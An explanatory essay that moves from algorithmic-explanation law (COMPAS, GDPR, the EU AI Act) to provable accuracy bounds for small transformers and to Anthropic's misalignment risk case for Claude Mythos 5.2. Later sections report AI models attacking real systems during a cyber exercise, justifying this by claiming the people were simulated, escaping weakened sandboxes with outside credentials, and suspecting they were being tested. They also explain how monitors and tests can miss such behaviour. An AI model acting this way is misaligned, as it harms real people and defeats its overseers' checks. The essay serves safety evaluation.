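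In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores on the grounds that the scores were only advice. Reports that include a score must warn the court that the company behind COMPAS has kept the weights secret. Rudin and colleagues point out that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defendant does.

European law gives people more, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles anyone subject to an automated decision to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data (case C-203/22). The case concerned an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court said that handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but that telling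 the person how far different data would have changed the result might be.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The ruling doesn't require companies to use readable models, but the words "actually applied" make it risky to rely on a surrogate that nobody has checked against the original. A statement about how different data would have changed the result is easier to defend, because the company can get it by running the model.

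The GDPR generally doesn't cover police and criminal courts when they handle data for law enforcement, so this ruling wouldn't directly help a defendant scored by a tool like COMPAS. The EU's AI Act is more relevant. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Other tools that police use to assess the risk of reoffending are classified as high-risk.

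Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the law can make exceptions.

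Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The Commission did not propose postponing Article 86, but the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, so it is hard to use before the classification takes effect. The article requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but sets no standard for how closely they must match what the system computes.

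## Proving accuracy bounds for a small transformer

Nobody knew how far the surrogate models for COMPAS might be from the original. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer small enough that they could prove a limit on this kind of error. They simplified their account of how the network works, calculated the largest error the simplifications could introduce, and proved a minimum accuracy for the real network.

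### The network and the theorem

The task is to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with one layer and about 8,300 parameters. It has attention but lacks the MLP layers that a language model would also have. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random seeds. On average, the models answered 99.92% of all possible four-number sequences correctly.

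The researchers studied one model's parameters and found that it works in two steps. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight it would give the number one below. The network then copies the numbers into its answer in proportion to their weights. For example, in the sequence 3, 60, 58, 10, the 60 gets about 92% of the weight and the 58 gets nearly all the rest, so the answer is 60. A third component, the direct path, carries the last number straight to the output and has little effect.

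The theorem is a lower bound *b* on accuracy:

E[*f*(correct answer, network's answer)] ≥ *b*

Here *f* is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and E averages over all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. To find *b*, the researchers wrote programs that calculate a number from a network's weights. They proved that, for any network with this design, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. A complete proof consists of that general argument and a record of the program's calculations for one network. The researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in those calculations.

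### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The longest proof runs the network on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention blends the numbers in a sequence. To cover the sequence 5, 60, 20, 12, it checks simpler sequences that keep the largest number (60) and the last number (12), with at most one other value (5 or 20). If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. The proof has to consider at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers.

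Still shorter proofs treat all the values well below the largest number as one case and assume the most harmful one. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variations on this last kind. These are some of the average results:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
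| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group them, but add worst cases separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group them and use the cheapest simplification of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

The 95.3% bound leaves about 790,000 sequences unaccounted for, although an average model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

The third and fourth rows differ because the worst cases for two parts of the network may not be able to occur together. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer's score when the last number is 12 and subtracts 10 when it is 40, while another part does the opposite. The total is always 0, but adding the separate worst cases gives −20. Accounting for the shared variation before taking the worst cases doubled the average bound with almost no extra computation.

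Short proofs matter more for longer sequences. Checking every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The three-number method proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. The researchers tested their strategies on 604 other models, with sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers.

### Simplifying the attention step

A table of 64 by 64 scores determines how much attention each number gets, given the last number in the sequence. The table is the product of four smaller matrices, and nearly all of it follows one pattern, in which a number's score depends only on its size. A short proof can use this as follows:

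1. Replace the table with its main patterns, which are cheap to calculate.
2. Find a limit *r* on how much the omitted remainder could change the difference between two numbers' scores.
3. Assume that the remainder favours the wrong number by the full amount, and calculate the least attention the largest number could get.
4. Subtract the worst effects of copying the other numbers and of the direct path.
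5. Count the sequence as correct only if the right answer is still ahead.

Take the sequence 3, 60, 57, 10. The network divides its scores by √32 before using them, and each step up in size then adds about 1.24. The lead of 60 over 57 is therefore 3.72, less any error. If we ignore the two small numbers, the share of attention on 60 is at least

*A* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(3.72 − *r*/√32)))

Suppose copying 60 puts the right answer 7 points ahead, while copying 57 could put a wrong answer 40 points ahead. Both figures are close to typical values for the model the researchers examined. If the direct path could reduce the right answer's lead by another 3 points, the guaranteed lead is 7*A* − 40(1 − *A*) − 3.

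| How the proof limits the remainder | *r* | Least attention on 60 | Guaranteed lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and find the true value | 1.85 | 97% | 2.5 |
| Multiply out part of the product and compare entries | 5.67 | 94% | 1.1 |
| Use the most that the whole remainder can stretch an input | 10.7 | 86% | −2.5 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch an input | 43 | 2% | −42 |
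| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 0% | −43 |

The values of *r* for that model come from the researchers. The network is the same in every row, but in the last three rows the proof has to count the sequence as a failure. The first method gives the best limit, but it requires the long calculation that a short proof is meant to avoid.

The choice of method also greatly affects the real bounds. When the researchers used the second method for both attention and the direct path, they proved that this model has an accuracy of at least 63.5%. A version that used less compute and multiplied out none of the attention matrices raised *r* to 97 and lowered the bound to 29.3%.

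### How harmless errors make a bound useless

The fourth method gives such a loose bound because it multiplies the largest stretch from each matrix without checking whether those stretches occur in the same direction. Suppose one matrix multiplies errors by 4 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 4 in those same directions. The method multiplies 4 by 4 and allows for a factor of 16, although the two matrices together reduce every error to 0.4 of its size. In the real network, the four remainders can stretch an input by about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which gives a product of about 30 and a limit of 43 on the difference between two scores.

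Errors that add up cause a similar problem. If the right answer leads by 10 points and a proof omits 100 small terms, each worth 0.2 points in either direction, the omitted terms could total 20 points in the worst case, so the proof fails. But if the signs were independent coin flips, the total would typically be about 2, and the chance of losing the whole lead would be less than one in a million. A proof can't use that fact unless someone shows that the terms behave like coin flips.

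Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle. They speculate that there is often no short, understandable explanation for why a network's errors don't build up. The worst-case error could grow with each added layer. If each layer could double an error, an error of 0.01 could reach about 10 after ten layers.

A better explanation reduces the problem because it leaves less of the model unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, bounds were generally tighter for models whose attention scores fitted the single pattern more closely. A bound can therefore be used to measure how faithful an explanation is to the model. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses such bounds to compare competing explanations of networks trained on a mathematical task, and finds that its own explanation gives tighter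 bounds with shorter proofs.

### Estimating behaviour without assuming the worst

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is trying to do this by calculating a network's average behaviour from its structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes that such an estimate should be at least as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computation:

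(estimate − true average)² ≤ *ε*² × variance of the output

where the method may use as much computation as 1/*ε*² runs of the network. If a network is right half the time and the budget is 10,000 runs, the error should be no more than about 0.005. In the full version of the proposal, this only has to hold on average over many questions about the network.

The estimate must not rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's method would adjust its estimate for only those 100 inputs, so the estimate would stay close to 0 until the method had an explanation that covered the others. This could make the method less vulnerable to a model that behaves well only in tests, but its estimate will be poor if the explanation is missing.

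A good explanation could also reveal failures that are too rare to sample. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has achieved its goal for some networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that starts from the distribution of inputs and calculates approximate averages, variances and more complex correlations for each layer in turn, without running the network. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations in networks with four hidden layers of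 256 neurons. For rare events, its estimate was sometimes within 30% of the true probability even when that probability was 100 times too low for sampling to measure with a similar amount of computation.

These estimates are accurate on average over random networks, so they don't guarantee a maximum error for any particular one. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the method, notes that it breaks down as networks get deeper. The method also assumes random weights, so it would miss the structure that training creates.

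### The largest networks covered so far

The random networks have about 330,000 weights, but the trained networks that researchers can explain are much smaller. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For one with 10 parameters, researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand another with 32 parameters. In one with 432 parameters, they could explain only five of the 16 neurons, and only approximately. They didn't account for the error in those approximations, and would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate as good as one from sampling.

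Gross and colleagues could cover a network with about 8,300 parameters because they accepted a looser bound and could check the remaining cases in their task by computer. *AlgZoo* requires an estimate that competes with sampling, which is a harder standard to meet even for a smaller network.

Researchers have extended these proofs to MLP layers, which Gross and colleagues' network lacked. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how an MLP layer helps a network add numbers the way hours add on a clock, and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

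Available results establish much less about language models. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) certifies claims about models trained to follow instructions, such as that no single attention head (a component that performs one attention step) or pair of heads is enough for a task. The certificates rely on queries to the model and appear to be statistical rather than proofs that cover every input. They also concern which parts of a model a task needs, a much narrower question than whether the model has the intended goal.

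Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve simple maths problems from an analysis of how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. Still, he thinks it should be possible in principle to explain such a model, and hopes an automated search could find the explanation.

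An auditor might also need access to the training process. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training creates it.

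### Proving the wrong property

Gross and colleagues' method could in principle apply to any formally definable measure of performance. For their network, the definition captures almost perfectly what the designers want, but the bound assumes that all sequences are equally likely. The copying step reliably favours the right number only when that number is above about 6, and sequences containing only smaller numbers make up about one in 7,000. A network could get all of those wrong and still be more than 99.98% accurate. If users entered mostly small numbers, the theorem would still be true, but they could infer little from it about the accuracy they would get.

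For most systems, the right property is much harder to write down. A proof that the hospital algorithm predicted costs accurately would have supported using the wrong target. Even the exam for *ε*-value alignment takes the human's reward function as given.

ARC's approach has the same gap. *Competing with sampling* considers a detector *C* that outputs 1 if it judges a model's output catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate and reduce is

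E[*C*(*M*(*x*))]

where *M* is the model and *x* an input. Suppose one output in 1,000 is catastrophic and the detector recognises 90% of those, with no false alarms. A perfect estimate would be 0.0009, not 0.001. If training removed every output that the detector recognised and changed nothing else, one in 10,000 outputs would still be catastrophic, but the estimate would be zero. A model more capable than the detector might also learn to fool it.

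One possible remedy is to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. It describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. The specification would have to distinguish improving the world from persuading the user that it has improved. In the vault example, even a proof that the camera will show the diamond would not prove that the diamond is there.

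## The risk rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Nobody can yet prove an accuracy bound for a model the size of Claude, but developers still have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to use and release. Anthropic made such a decision in November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access.

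Anthropic rated the model as low risk for unsafe high-stakes behaviour. The rating concerns catastrophic harm from misalignment, which here means that the model pursues something its developers didn't intend.

### Anthropic's argument

The model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests, treats this risk as a change from an earlier assessment. Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), calls it a "delta". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, explains the reasoning most fully. Its argument rests on eight claims.

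| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that is pervasive but undiscovered | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
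| 6 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Yes |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

Claims 2 to 4 are about whether the model has dangerous goals, and claims 1, 5 and 6 are about whether it could do much harm if it had them. Roughly, the argument limits the total

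P(catastrophe) ≤ Σ P(a kind of misalignment) × P(safeguards fail, given that kind)

where the sum covers every kind of misalignment. If "very unlikely" meant 2% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, undiscovered pervasive misalignment would add at most 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. Claim 7 matters because the sum leaves out any threat that nobody thought of.

Since the safeguards are only somewhat likely to stop a pervasively misaligned model, the risk rating depends heavily on claim 3. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models suggests that pervasive misalignment is unlikely. Experience with training processes that researchers designed adversarially suggests that it is somewhat unlikely, as does an examination of how Anthropic trained these models. Anthropic also judges it unlikely given the results of its alignment assessment, which tests the models themselves.

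None of these judgements is as strong as "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. Combining them is reasonable if each would expose a different kind of mistake, but much less reasonable if one mistake could affect them all.

The *Risk Report* also states four doubts. The models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine claim 1. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the alignment assessment. And context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than claim 4 assumes.

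Keeping a model private would not remove the risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic didn't plan to release Model 2. But the *Risk Report* considers a catastrophe less likely to come from outside use than from use inside Anthropic, so much of its argument depends on the internal safeguards. These include sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, reviews of code changes, and monitors that check transcripts afterwards.

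Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 remains low. But he describes such marginal judgements as "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The table partly supports this description, since its judgements are in words and no formula derives them from the evidence.

### From "very low" to "low"

In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low. The rating rose to low in August. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

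One of these happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Its researchers asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

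UK AISI then recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. Correcting the model's information about its situation would probably not be enough to prevent the attacks, because it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

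Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each case, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet.

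### The sandbox comparison

Anthropic also tested how often its models would leave a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
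|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement over Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size. The difference between Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) and Opus 5.5 (3.3%) means little, because reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 120,000 separate scenarios for each model. A rate of 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32, although a weakened sandbox offers more opportunities than a model should have in ordinary use.

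These results bear mainly on claim 2, because Anthropic already knew about this kind of behaviour. They are weaker evidence on claims 3 and 4, which concern faults that nobody has found. A model can stop leaving sandboxes because it has better goals, or because training discouraged that particular behaviour.

Mythos 5.2 might also have recognised that it was being tested. According to Pogorelec, it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. As an extreme case, suppose Mythos 5 never recognised a scenario as a test, while Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly in the scenarios it recognised and as badly as Mythos 5 in the rest. Mythos 5.2 would then have had to recognise 1 − 3.1/39 = 92% of the scenarios to score 3.1% rather than Mythos 5's 39%.

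Suspicion may not explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 scored almost the same while voicing suspicion less often, and suspecting a simulation doesn't always make these models behave better. In the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 used its belief that people were simulated as a reason to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that its surroundings are simulated.

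### When the model suspects a test

UK AISI also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The simplest reason to expect tests to predict real use is that the model can't tell them apart, and the finding removes that reason. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. However, considering the possibility of a test is different from being convinced of it, and the model might behave the same way in real use if it were just as often suspicious there.

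Anthropic has responded partly by measuring the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that natural language autoencoders had already revealed Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. The company also monitors real use inside Anthropic, where the model's actions count whether or not it thinks it is being tested. After the cybersecurity incidents, it searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other evaluations.

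Monitoring also has weaknesses. It usually relies on another language model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

### What zero failures can show

Even a model that never suspected a test could hide a rare failure by chance. If it fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is

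(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with the tests at 95% confidence. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

A system that passes all 3,000 tests could therefore still fail thousands of times in a widely used product. If a single failure could be catastrophic, even a failure rate of one in 10 million may be too high, and ruling it out would take about 30 million tests.

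Serious failures can be rare. The cybersecurity incidents amounted to three cases in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000. A random sample of 3,000 of those transcripts would have had a 94% chance of including none of the three. In UK AISI's exercise, by contrast, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differed, but they show how much a failure rate can depend on the situation.

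The bound also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, but in 96% of them it considers that it might be in an evaluation, and it always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120 tests then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect an evaluation. With no failures in 120 tests, the highest plausible failure rate is about 2.5%, or 25 times the original figure. If the model suspected an evaluation in every test, the results would set no limit on its failure rate when it didn't suspect one.

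Even 2.5% may be too optimistic. The model could have suspected some of the 120 tests without showing it, and scenarios that don't raise suspicion may not be typical of real use.

More generally, if the failure rate in use could be higher than the rate in tests by up to *d*, the bound becomes

failure rate in use ≤ 3/*n* + *d*

If *d* is one percentage point, 3,000 tests with no failures give a limit of 1.1%, and 3 million give 1.0001%, so beyond a certain point, more tests of the same kind barely lower the limit. Evaluators would learn more by reducing *d*, for example by making tests more realistic, or by estimating *d* from transcripts of real use.

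### How far developers trust interpretability

Examining a model's internals could help because it doesn't rely only on what the model does in a test. This matters more as models put less of their reasoning in writing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

But two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". It now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, choosing those where its skills give it an advantage and measuring progress empirically.

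On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into understandable parts. It now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey writes that investigating an incident often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs may not show.

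Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A tool can be useful without meeting that standard. If a monitor that reads outputs catches 90% of dangerous actions, and one that reads activations catches half of the remainder, together they catch 95%. An activation monitor that caught only half of all dangerous actions would be a poor defence on its own. Interpretability is also better at detecting a problem than at ruling one out. If a description mentions a hidden motive, investigators can look for other evidence of it, but a description that mentions none may have missed one, just as descriptions in earlier experiments never mentioned hints that were present in the activations.

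### Combining imperfect checks

A developer that waited for a conclusive check would never release a model or use one internally. The case for acting on several imperfect checks is that each can catch what the others miss. For example, different AuditBench tools succeeded on different planted behaviours. If behavioural tests, examination of the model's internals and monitoring during a trial period each independently missed 20% of dangerous models, only 0.8% (0.2³) would pass all three.

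The objection is that the checks' errors may be correlated. Suppose 15% of dangerous models have some property that defeats all three checks. If each check also missed about 6% of the other dangerous models, its overall miss rate would still be 20%, but about 15% of dangerous models would pass all three. This would greatly affect a decision if one model in ten is dangerous and the checks never raise false alarms.

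| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that each check misses | 20% | 20% |
| Dangerous models that pass all three | 0.8% | 15% |
| Chance that a model which passes all three is dangerous | 0.09% | 1.6% |

Knowing how often each check fails on its own isn't enough to tell which column applies. Researchers could find out by running all the checks on the same model organisms and counting how often they fail together, although the checks may miss different things when traits are planted than when they arise naturally.

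Evaluation awareness could cause a shared blind spot, because it can affect Anthropic's tests, automated audits and outside evaluations at once. Using similar models as judges could cause another. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of the transcripts in Anthropic's search, and the *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the report's argument. A reviewer that shares a flaw with the model it reviews might accept the same bad justification. Using another company's model may not solve this, since Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several providers.

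The transcript search shows how hard it is to judge such a check. It found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. But a search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time, so this result can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the search misses about half of all incidents. Even this limit assumes that undiscovered incidents are as easy to recognise as the known ones, which could be wrong if the same feature hid an incident from both the original search and the later one.

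Evidence from ordinary use is less affected by some of these problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument about the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. A developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't yet have that evidence, and weeks of safe use can't rule out a failure that is rare or needs an unusual opportunity.
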